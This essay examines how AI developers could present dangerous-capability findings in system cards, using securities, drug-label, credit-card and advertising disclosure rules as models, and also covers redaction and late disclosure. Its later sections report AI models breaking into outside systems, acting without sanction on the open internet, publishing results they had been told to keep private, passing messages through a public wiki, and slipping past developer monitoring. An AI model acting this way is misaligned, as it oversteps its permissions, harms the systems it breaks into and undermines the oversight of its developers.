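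General warnings about what AI "could" do also can't show that a risk has changed, because they would read the same before and after the change. In its latest risk report, for example, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to an article republished by Webull, a trading platform. The company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because of uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

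Neither the Associated Press nor CBS News mentions a capability threshold or a test score in its account of the filing. The filing may still include them, since reporters choose what is quotable. But people who followed the story in the news learned only that Anthropic's technology might threaten humanity, and not that the company had judged one of its models to be near its threshold for novel biological weapons.

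Readers disagreed about the tone. Mills called these the "wildest" risk factors in the history of public offerings, and wrote that some people see the catastrophic ones as Silicon Valley science fiction. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot". He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as routine, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

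Mowshowitz has the better case on substance, though the complaint about length is also fair. A company can write 70,000 words about risk and still understate the worst risk, particularly if it gives human extinction about as much space as its dependence on Taiwanese chips. He also found the document highly repetitive.

The warnings did not noticeably deter buyers. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal reports an offer price of $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and an opening price of $111.50. Anthropic had filed an amended version on 2 November, so the wording buyers received may differ from what reporters described in October.

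### What carries over to system cards

The SEC's formatting rules (a two-page limit, descriptive headings and equal prominence for the less flattering number) would work in a system card with little change, and an outsider could check compliance in a few minutes. Anthropic's prospectus shows that the rules should also require the summary to separate findings about the model being released from warnings about AI in general, because the general warnings are more dramatic and will otherwise draw attention away from those findings.

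The buried facts test carries over to AI documentation too, but it has to assume a different reader. Judges who expect investors to combine facts from several filings have in mind people who chose to risk their money and can pay for advice. That expectation is already harsh for someone with a small pension. It would be unreasonable for a member of the public who never chose to deal with the developer and can't be expected to spend 245 hours on a spreadsheet.

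Most of these legal duties don't carry over to AI model documentation. The main federal anti-fraud rule covers statements made in connection with buying or selling a security. Other rules depend on a shareholder vote or on a document filed with the SEC. Someone harmed by a pathogen that a model helped to design hasn't traded a security or voted as a shareholder, so securities law offers them no claim. A developer can also release a model the day it publishes the model card, so there is no equivalent of the remedy in Vento, where the judge stopped the vote because shareholders had not yet received the missing information.

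Anthropic's listing narrows this gap slightly. The anti-fraud rule also covers statements outside formal filings, such as the public denials of merger talks that shareholders sued over in Basic. If Anthropic buried a serious finding under a reassuring launch post and its share price fell when the finding came out, shareholders might have a case. But their case would depend on the price falling, and news of a dangerous capability can raise it. Investors could easily read the news that a model rivals world-class biologists as evidence that Anthropic has an excellent product.

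## Warning formats in medicine, consumer credit and advertising

A doctor choosing a drug or a shopper choosing a credit card usually has only minutes to find out what could go wrong, so US regulators have prescribed formats for the most important information. Drug labels open with a short summary that points to the full text, credit card offers include a table with the same rows for every lender, and advertisers must put warnings where people will notice them. A one-page summary of findings in a system card could combine these ideas. But the existing formats work because an agency can order a warning and because there is a common unit of measurement, and the summary would have neither.

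### The boxed warning on prescription drugs

The full label of a US prescription drug is a long technical document, written mainly for the people who prescribe it. The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) added a summary called Highlights and a table of contents for new and recently approved drugs. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration.) Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a label presents the most serious risks at three levels of detail:

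1. The Highlights contain a summary of the boxed warning, in bold type inside a border and no longer than 20 lines. Its heading, in capitals, must include the word "WARNING" and identify the subject. A fixed sentence below the heading sends readers to the complete warning.
2. The complete boxed warning comes first in the full text. It briefly explains the risk and gives the number of the section that contains the details.
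3. That section, on contraindications (situations in which nobody should use the drug) or on warnings and precautions, gives the full account.

The rest of the Highlights must fit on half a page of small type in two columns. Wherever the Highlights refer to the full text, the company must add the section number in brackets. In a system card, such a number would direct readers from a term such as "CB-1" to its definition. The Code of Federal Regulations also places the boxed warning before the section on what the drug is for, so doctors reach the worst risk before the benefits.

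The FDA may require a boxed warning on a drug for certain contraindications or serious warnings, particularly where the risk could lead to death or serious injury. The regulation sets no numerical cut-off. The evidence normally comes from patients, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough when no clinical data exist. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are more like the animal evidence, because researchers cannot ethically let volunteers build and use a real weapon. If a system card could include a warning only after proof of actual harm, the warning would come too late to prevent that harm.

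The FDA's nonbinding guidance on *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* is meant to help both drug applicants and the agency's reviewers draft these sections. AI developers have no such reviewer, and under the three state laws no official can order a developer to put a finding in a boxed warning. A fixed list of triggers would have to replace some of the FDA reviewers' role.

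Two smaller rules would be easy to copy. If a drug has no contraindications, the company must write "None", so readers can tell a clean result from a missing one. The Highlights must also list major changes to the most important sections, with dates, for at least a year. In the full text, a vertical line in the margin marks the new wording. A similar line in a system card, marking changes since the previous model's card, would help readers such as Mowshowitz, who skims whatever looks the same as last time.

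### The credit card table

Credit card companies once had more freedom over how they presented their terms. The Federal Reserve Board (2000) found that some companies' disclosures were fairly straightforward while others' were difficult to use. The Board wanted more consistency so that people could compare offers.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Credit and charge card applications and solicitations*, part of Regulation Z, sets out the rules that resulted from this process. A company that sends out an offer or application must include a table of rates and fees whose headings, content and layout are substantially similar to an official model. The table may contain only what the rules require or permit, so any other information, including marketing, must go outside it.

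The rules also fix the units. Interest rates must be annual, and the rate for purchases must be in at least 16-point type. If a card has a $10 monthly fee, the company must also print the annual total of $120, with the total in bold but not the monthly fee. Someone comparing it with a card that charges $100 a year can see from the same row in both tables that the first card costs $20 more.

Several rules stop card companies from showing only their favorable terms. If the interest rate depends on the applicant's credit record, the company may list the possible rates or give the range, but it can't show only the lowest. It must label an introductory rate as introductory and show the rate that follows. It may leave out most table rows that don't apply, but if a card has no grace period (time to repay without interest), it must state that in the table.

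Limiting a table to adverse findings would change system cards considerably. Such a table would have excluded most of the "most important things to know" in OpenAI's Astra overview, because they were favorable.

The rule for when the table appears is also useful. Every card offer includes one, whether its terms are good or bad, so nobody has to decide whether a fee is important enough to disclose. If every new model likewise came with a findings page, a developer couldn't avoid publishing one by deciding that it had nothing serious to report.

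Even with fixed rows, AI models would be harder to compare than credit cards, because AI has no equivalent of the annual percentage rate. OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "CB-2" could appear in the same row of two tables and mean different things. Even scores on the same test may not be comparable. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Nearly all the reported combinations of model and test lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

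A common layout would still help. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that the lack of a standard structure confuses organisations trying to compare AI systems against their own needs. It also proposes giving each safety hazard a standard identifier, which would make one finding easier to follow through a launch post, a card and a risk report. But the rows would be most reliable for comparing successive models from the same developer, provided the developer kept its tests and thresholds the same.

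### Why a link or footnote can fail the FTC's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, also uses the phrase "clear and conspicuous", but its standard is probably much more demanding than California's in SB 53. Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a disclosure must be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Nothing else in the advertisement should contradict or soften it. Online, it should also be unavoidable.

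In one example from the FTC's guides, an influencer is paid to promote vitamins. The disclosure fails if people can see the endorsement straight away but have to click a link labelled "more" to learn about the payment. The guides interpret the law and aren't themselves binding on companies. EditFast's *Influencer Marketing Editing and Proofreading Services*, a page by an editing company, quotes a stricter FTC rule that is binding. Under that rule, a disclosure isn't clear and conspicuous if a consumer must take any action, such as clicking a link, to see it.

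The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), a staff guide for online advertisers, tells companies to assume that people don't read a whole web page, just as they don't read every word on a printed one. It isn't enough that some consumers might find a disclosure, so a footnote far from the claim it qualifies can fail. Links can work for long or complicated details, but labels such as "details" or "more information" are probably inadequate because they give people no reason to click. The staff thought a disclosure of serious health and safety information was unlikely to be effective if people could reach it only through a link.

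The staff's ultimate test was whether consumers receive the information. They suggested checking how many people click on a link and how long they stay on the page, and said that if people don't follow the link, the company needs another method. AI developers could easily run the same checks on the link from a launch post to a system card.

A launch post that links to a 300-page PDF under the words "system card" would do badly on this test. The label doesn't mention danger, and readers who click still have to search the document for the disclosure. The FTC's staff wanted links to lead directly to it.

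The test wouldn't cover every finding, though. The FTC mostly requires a disclosure when a company has made a claim that would mislead people without it. Anthropic arguably made such a claim in the Fable 5 launch post, which promised to discuss each new safeguard but left out the hidden one. But if a post never mentions biological weapons, it may not contain a claim that needs a disclosure. The FTC also asks whether the information is important to a consumer's decision to buy or use the product, and someone who wants help with spreadsheets may not care what the model knows about viruses. The FTC's definition also doesn't settle the meaning of SB 53, since the staff noted that such phrases may have different meanings under other statutes.

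### Balancing risks and benefits in drug advertisements

Drug companies that advertise a drug's benefits must present a fair balance of its benefits and risks. The government announced a crackdown in September 2025, partly because companies were failing to do this, according to Particle.news' *FDA Escalates Crackdown on Drug Ads, Moves to Close ‘Adequate Provision’ Loophole*.

The current dispute is about how much risk information the advertisement itself must contain. Before 1997, television drug advertisements had to summarize the risks on the label, which made most of them impractical. The FDA then let companies state only the major risks and tell viewers where to find the rest, an arrangement known as "adequate provision". *Drug Ads Changed Everything* (2026), from the Independent Medical Alliance, an advocacy group that supports ending adequate provision, puts spending on television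 drug advertisements at $220 million in 1996 and $5.96 billion in 2025. A 2023 rule, listed in Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026), requires the statement of major risks to be "clear, conspicuous, and neutral".

The Department of Health and Human Services calls adequate provision a loophole and blames the advertising that followed for confusing patients and creating inappropriate demand for drugs. The FDA plans to propose a rule in December 2026 that would end adequate provision. According to Levy and Wasserstein's *Coming Soon* (2026), companies would have to put the full summary of risks back into broadcast advertisements, which could make the advertisements too long to afford. The FDA once said that listing the same side effects as in print would take "many minutes" (AgencyIQ, *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising*). In July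 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban direct-to-consumer prescription drug advertisements altogether, arguing that neither new rules nor tougher enforcement could adequately address the harm (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*, 2026).

The existing drug rule is probably the best model for launch posts. A post that only links to the system card gives readers less information than a television drug advertisement does. Including every finding in the post would cost far less than buying airtime, but many readers would stop before the end. The developer should instead state each major finding in a sentence or two and link to the rest. Under fair balance, a developer that advertised its model's skill at designing viruses for gene therapy would also have to state, beside that claim, how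 close the model came to the threshold for novel weapons.

### Design choices for a system card

The last column of this table suggests how a system card could adapt each rule.

| Choice | Drug label | Credit card table | Advertising | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The company, but the FDA can require a box | The card company, following an official model | The advertiser | The developer, on a standard form, except for the outside tester's entry |
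| Trigger | A serious risk, as judged by the FDA | Every offer or application the rule covers | A claim that needs qualifying or, for drugs, any promotion of benefits | A page for every new model, with fixed triggers for what goes on it |
| Length | 20 lines for the box summary, half a page for the other Highlights | No page limit, but only permitted content | No fixed limit | One page, or two if there are many findings |
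| Fields | Fixed headings, mostly free text | Fixed rows and units | Free | Fixed and compulsory |
| Repetition in promotion | Advertisements must state the major risks | The table comes with the offer | Beside the claim | A sentence or two in the launch post |

Under the length limit, a developer with eight findings might reduce each to a phrase to fit them on one page, giving the most serious no more space than the least. The FDA avoids part of this problem by not counting the boxed warning toward the half-page limit for the Highlights. A findings page could similarly reserve space for any finding that a model reached or came close to a threshold.

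Reuel and colleagues chose not to make every field in their format compulsory, because forms that people must fill in by hand duplicate work and have not caught on in the past. Optional fields suit a database of 100,000 results, but on a findings page, a developer would be most tempted to leave blank the fields that readers need.

### A sample findings page

The page below is an illustration that Anthropic did not write or publish. It uses information about Mythos 5 from the system card and Anthropic's later account of its biology safeguards, and the page numbers refer to the edition of 11 June 2026.

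**Findings summary: Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (one underlying model)**

*This page does not include everything you need to assess the model. See the full system card.*

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model can probably speed up expert teams developing a new kind of biological weapon and materially improve their chances of success. It may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. |
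| Threshold status | Near Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2), but not over it. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons (CB-1). |
| Change from the last model | Worse. Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model. |
| Confidence | Significant uncertainty. The CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. |
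| Outside tester's view | None in the executive summary. (The tester would write this entry. If there was no tester, the developer would have to write "None".) |
| Safeguard | Fable 5, the public version, launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Vetted partners can use Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. A determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for instance by theft. |
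| Page reference | Page 18 for the overall risk and theft; page 33 for the threshold. |

This takes about a minute to read, and it includes two facts that Anthropic left out of its executive summary: the risk is the highest so far, and a state might get hold of the unprotected model. The entry for the outside tester would often be "None". Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks they examined.

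The form leaves out most of the evidence, including the rice-defence exercise and the weaknesses that Anthropic weighed against the exercise's results. A reader who sees only "near the threshold" can't tell that the evidence conflicts, or which part of it would have to change for the model to cross the threshold.

The confidence entry is also vague. "Significant uncertainty" could mean a 10% or a 40% chance that the model is already over the threshold, and Anthropic may not know which. If risk rises slightly with each of five releases, the comparison with the last model will show only a small change each time. Adding an older model as a fixed reference point would help.

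A developer could also fill in every field and still reveal very little, by writing "not crossed" for the threshold and "moderate" for confidence. A credit card company can't do this as easily, because an annual fee is a number that anyone with a bill can check. The page reference on a findings page lets readers check an entry, but someone still has to turn to page 33 and compare.

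## Wording the finding and withholding hazardous detail

A reader can judge a dangerous-capability finding only if the developer explains what it tested, whether safeguards were on, and what would have changed its conclusion. Almost none of this information would help an attacker. Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as the prompts that got a model to help design a pathogen, but they can still publish the conclusion and explain what they removed.

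### What STREAM asks developers to report

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 questions for developers to answer when they report a chemical or biological test, though some are alternatives to one another. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The table summarises the six groups of questions and applies them to the score on a set of virology questions, as reported in Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

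| What the developer should explain | What Anthropic wrote in the section on the virology test |
|---|---|
| Threat: which danger the test concerns, and what score would show or rule out the capability | It concerns known biological weapons. A score of 0.221 or more is "notable", but no score settles the matter |
| Test: how many questions, of what type, and how graded | Multiple-choice questions, some with images; earlier cards have the details |
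| Set-up: which version of the model, with which safeguards, and how testers drew out its abilities | Several scores in this group of tests come from an earlier version without safeguards, but the text doesn't specify which |
| Score: the average, the uncertainty and the number of runs | 0.58, averaged over all trials, with a margin of error on a chart |
| Comparison: how people did, and who they were | Experts averaged 0.221; no description of the experts |
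| Interpretation: the conclusion, and what would prove it wrong | With other results, it supports the view that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold |

An outsider can also use the questions to mark a report, applying the first five groups to each test and the last group once to the whole report. The mark reflects only how well the developer reported its tests, so a developer could do well by describing a poor test thoroughly or by giving an honest account of a very dangerous model.

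Details of a test's set-up can reverse a comparison between models. Anthropic recently updated the virology test to work with newer models' settings. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic published both pairs of scores and doesn't consider the differences meaningful. A developer that published only one pair could choose which model looked more capable.

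Few developers report results this thoroughly. Reuel and colleagues list STREAM among the existing reporting frameworks, most of which they say remain proposals. Their audit of AI benchmarks in general found that the median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete. For results reported by both developers and outsiders, developers supplied 0.0% of the settings needed to reproduce them and outsiders supplied 16.6%.

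A one-page summary has no room for 28 answers, and most of them belong in the body of the card. The answers about interpretation belong in the summary because readers can understand them without knowing any biology. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to predict how well models will do in the near future, state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and report notable disagreements. Anthropic's card includes a good example of a disagreement that an average would have hidden. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero out of four.

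### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test and report dangerous capabilities both before and after adding safeguards. The first result shows what someone could do with the model if they stole it or bypassed its safeguards, and the second shows what it can do for people who use it as the developer intended. The figures below are invented.

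| Steps in making a known pathogen that the model explains correctly (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 80% | 4% |
| Safeguards on | 2% | 2% |

If both developers published only the second row, the two models would look equally safe. But anyone who got around Model A's safeguards would have a very capable assistant, while anyone who got around Model B's would gain almost nothing. Publishing only the 80% would overstate the risk by suggesting that anybody with an account could get this help.

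Bowen and colleagues showed why both results matter by testing four models, all now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of the questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. Outsiders can usually only approximate the result without safeguards, which is a good reason to make developers publish it.

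For cybersecurity, Anthropic published only the scores with safeguards off because, with them on, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, does. The safeguards triggered consistently across the tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8. Leaving out the scores with safeguards on is reasonable as long as the safeguards hold, so readers also need to know how hard they are to break. Anthropic describes breaking them as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

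### When a true sentence misleads

A sentence such as "risk remains low" can be true and still mislead. US courts have considered many similar statements in securities cases, although securities law doesn't generally govern system cards.

Omnicare, a pharmacy company that served nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued, alleging kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company might say it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing the government disagrees.

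A reader of "we believe the risk remains low" will assume that the developer tested the model and that the evidence broadly supports the claim. Under the reasoning in Omnicare, the sentence would mislead if the developer had skipped the tests for this release, or if its main outside tester had reached the opposite conclusion. The developer wouldn't have to report every doubt, because the Court thought reasonable investors know that some facts will weigh against an opinion.

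A true conclusion can also mislead readers if the threshold has changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers only those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. "The model does not cross the threshold" is therefore accurate, but it will mislead anyone who remembers the old definition unless the developer mentions the change alongside it.

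In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break the ban on misleading statements in the main anti-fraud rule, even if another rule required the company to speak. The omission must make something the company did say misleading. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type that new shipping rules were about to restrict. Its share price fell about 41% after it announced a drop in storage contracts, and investors claimed it had failed to discuss the coming restriction as SEC rules required.

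A launch post that says biological risk "remains low" is misleading if the developer's own staff have just judged the risk to be higher than for any previous model, because "remains" suggests that nothing has changed. A ban on such half-truths alone would give developers a reason not to mention biology at all, so it needs to be combined with a duty to state the finding.

Companies often try to protect themselves by adding warnings. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a company generally isn't liable for a prediction that proves wrong if it adequately warned investors of the risks. In a leading case from 1993, bondholders sued over a prospectus for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, which stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. They lost because the prospectus specifically warned that the casino was unfinished, had no operating history and faced intense competition.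 The court said a blanket disclaimer would ordinarily not be enough.

"Risk remains low, although no safeguard is perfect" would fail this test because it is true of every model. "Risk remains low, but a state that stole the model could use its biological capabilities without our filters" is much better because it describes a specific way the judgement could be wrong. The doctrine also protects only predictions, not statements about the present. A developer whose models have already broken into real computers shouldn't merely warn that models "could" do so.

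### How Anthropic reported a changed rating

In the executive summary of its September card, Anthropic writes that it now assesses alignment risk "as low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests have made it less certain. This is a good way to report a change because it gives the old rating, the new one and a reason.

Including the old rating matters because the executive summary of the June card originally rated this risk "low" in error. Anthropic later corrected it, but a reader who compared the original edition with a September summary saying only "low" would have seen no change. Anthropic does write in the body of the September card that the risk "remains low", because there it is comparing the new model with its August risk report. It mentions the increase just beforehand, but anyone who quoted only the conclusion would leave it out.

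The summary still doesn't explain what happened in the tests, though a single sentence could have done so. Anthropic is almost certainly referring to the four incidents in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. In the fourth, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the open internet. The models were intentionally running without cyber safeguards in all four.

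A fuller explanation would also have covered how the incidents reflect on Anthropic's monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company discovered its three break-ins only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic's case for low risk depends partly on its ability to notice when a model misbehaves, and Mowshowitz questions whether it would. That specific doubt is more useful to a reader than the phrase "increased uncertainty".

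### A vague sentence rewritten

The same summary has a weaker passage on biological weapons. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold for replacing rare experts, and adds: "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty." Anthropic could have used evidence from the body of the card to write something like this:

> We judge that Mythos 5.1 cannot yet replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new chemical or biological weapon, but the evidence is mixed. In an exercise on protecting rice from an engineered fungus, graders could not reliably distinguish plans that general biologists wrote with the model from plans that specialists wrote with it. But no expert tester rated the model's help as equal to a world-leading expert's, and the model still makes mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

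The rewritten version is about ten times as long as the original sentence, and none of it would help anyone make a weapon. It still doesn't say what result would change Anthropic's mind, which STREAM recommends including and only Anthropic can supply.

### Which details could help an attacker

Developers can usually separate a finding from the details that make it hazardous. The last column suggests what to publish in each case.

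| Detail | Could it help an attacker? | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers about making a pathogen | Yes | A harmless example of similar difficulty |
| Prompts that got around the safeguards | Yes, and they may also work on other models | That testers succeeded, and how long it took |
| The exact step at which the model helps most | Often | The general kind of help, such as planning or design |
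| Weaknesses in monitoring | Yes, until the developer fixes them | That weaknesses exist, and how they affect the overall judgement |
| Threshold status, confidence, and change since the last model | Rarely | All of it |

Announcing that a model is close to a biological-weapons threshold could attract people who want such a weapon, a kind of risk that McCaslin and colleagues call an attention hazard. But an attacker with access to the model can find out by trying it, and one who plans to steal it can guess its status from its performance in ordinary biology. The public usually can't find out unless the developer discloses it. The case for a short delay is strongest for a model that anyone can download, since its developer can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them.

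### Redaction rules and practice

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Embarrassment isn't a permitted reason, but a developer may find it easy to class an unflattering result as a trade secret. The developer also doesn't have to show anyone the redacted text when it publishes the document.

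Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for redactions in a pilot risk report. Some text would directly increase the risk of misuse, and other text would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic has to weigh the public's interest against its own to apply the second reason.

Anthropic redacted some weaknesses in its monitoring from the 186-page public version of its August 2026 risk report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content. That is a sensible thing to withhold. But Anthropic also removed many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It relies on those measures to conclude that AI hasn't doubled the company's pace of progress, so outsiders can't check one of the main reasons for an important safety judgement. In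 the contents list of the February report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't even tell what the subject was.

Regulators and outside reviewers sometimes receive more detail than the public does. The EU's AI Office gets full model reports. Anthropic showed METR everything it had removed from the 2025 pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that, for an earlier review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to tell readers whenever non-public evidence has influenced its conclusions.

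### Hiding a hazard or an embarrassment

Readers can't tell whether redacted text is dangerous or merely embarrassing. Anthropic's own model raised a version of this concern about the August report. According to The Next Web, the company had Mythos 5 review the draft and asked, among other things, whether it had redacted too much. The model objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about model alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have described the incident abstractly and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published the objection and called the model's criticisms fair, but still left the incident out.

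The same report is also evidence that Anthropic publishes embarrassing things. It disclosed that for 11 months its biological-weapons filters hadn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, which affected about 133 million exchanges. A company determined to hide its failures would probably have left this out. Mowshowitz thought more highly of Anthropic after reading the report, but only on the assumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check from what the company chose to reveal.

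One remedy is to describe each redaction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy now requires it to disclose redactions in its public risk reports. A useful disclosure would give the subject, the approximate length, the reason, and whether the missing text makes the developer's conclusion look stronger or weaker. Here is an invented example: "We removed two pages about an incident during training because they describe a security weakness. The incident makes us slightly less confident that we would detect misbehaviour." The second sentence of the example is the most valuable, because readers learn from it which way to adjust their view without learning what the weakness is.

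A developer could still write that sentence dishonestly, so somebody else needs to check it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and including a statement from that party in the model report. METR's reviews are close to this, but they depend on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk reports, but it hadn't done so for the August one. An AI model's opinion of its developer's redactions is a poor substitute for an independent check, even if it was candid in this case.

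A rule on prominence could avoid much of the problem by banning redactions from the findings page. Threshold status, confidence and change since the last model are conclusions, which a developer can nearly always state without describing the method behind them. If an entry would help an attacker, the developer should word it more generally, and the outside reviewer should confirm on the same page that the general version is fair.

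## Disclosing findings made after release

A developer keeps learning about a model after it publishes the system card. Outside testers finish their work, staff reread old test logs, and users come across behaviour that no test covered. But under SB 53 a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If it learns something alarming about a model it hasn't changed, it has no clear duty to update the report. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published serious findings months after the events, and OpenAI acknowledged some of its cases only after outsiders had reported them.

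### Late and missing documents

Late documentation is an older problem. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying the release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. California's law has since weakened both explanations, because it bases the duty to report on the computing power used to train a model and whether the developer has released it. Labels such as "experimental" therefore shouldn't help much.

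The law does less about models that a company keeps to itself. In May 2026 OpenAI publicised an unreleased model's achievements in mathematics. On 20 July it disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn the same model from internal use because of safety concerns. OpenAI had told the model to keep some benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened and two months after publicising the model's achievements. Those dates put the incident before the publicity, though OpenAI may not have known about it yet.

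OpenAI wasn't obliged to publish a system card for a model it hadn't released, but readers of the May announcement learned how impressive the model was two months before they learned how it had behaved. A disclosure rule could prevent this delay by applying from a developer's first public claim about a model's abilities, if that comes before release.

### Corrections that matter and corrections that don't

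When Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on 25 June 2026, its changelog listed a corrected alignment risk rating in the executive summary and a repaired hyperlink. Someone who had read the first edition could ignore the hyperlink, but would need to know the rating's old wording, its new wording, and whether Anthropic had changed its assessment or fixed a drafting error, since the edit alone doesn't show which. The reason is especially important when a correction makes the developer's product look safer, as this one did.

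That reader would also have to find out that a correction existed. A PDF saved on 9 June doesn't update itself, and neither does a news story that quoted it. Software companies deal with this by sending security notices to a mailing list, and AI developers could easily do the same.

In their proposal for a "living" system card, Sidhpurwala and colleagues give an example of a better changelog. In their scenario, a health chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice when users frame questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the hazard a number, strengthens a filter and publishes a new version of the card. The changelog entry names the hazard, summarises the fix and lists the parts of the card that changed.

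The entry has two weaknesses. Its label for the change, "Minor (safety enhancement)", is an odd description of stopping a health chatbot from giving dangerous advice, and its link goes to an incident report that only the company can read. An earlier entry in the same log, about reducing delays, is more helpful in one respect because it includes a note that the change affected no safety components, so readers who care only about safety can skip it. A system card could go further by having two lists, with changes to findings first and editorial fixes below.

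Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect engineers to complain about the extra work, and suggest generating most of the card automatically from the software that builds the system. That should work for version numbers and filter settings, but someone will still have to explain why a risk rating changed.

### When developers found incidents and when the public heard

The incidents below are findings about behaviour, not capability tests, though they are also evidence of what the models can do outside human control.

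| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When and where the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July, in a post devoted to the incidents |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system | January 2026 | August | 9 September, in a long post on alignment |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | May and June 2026 | Date unclear, but before outsiders reported it | 4 September, in a report by outside researchers |

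Anthropic acted quickly once it began looking for incidents. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents the next day, notified the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. But the earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

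Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI-assisted review of 141,000 transcripts also missed an incident from January. The company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* dates the discovery to August, so Anthropic learned of the incident about seven months after it happened, and the public learned of it at least a week after that.

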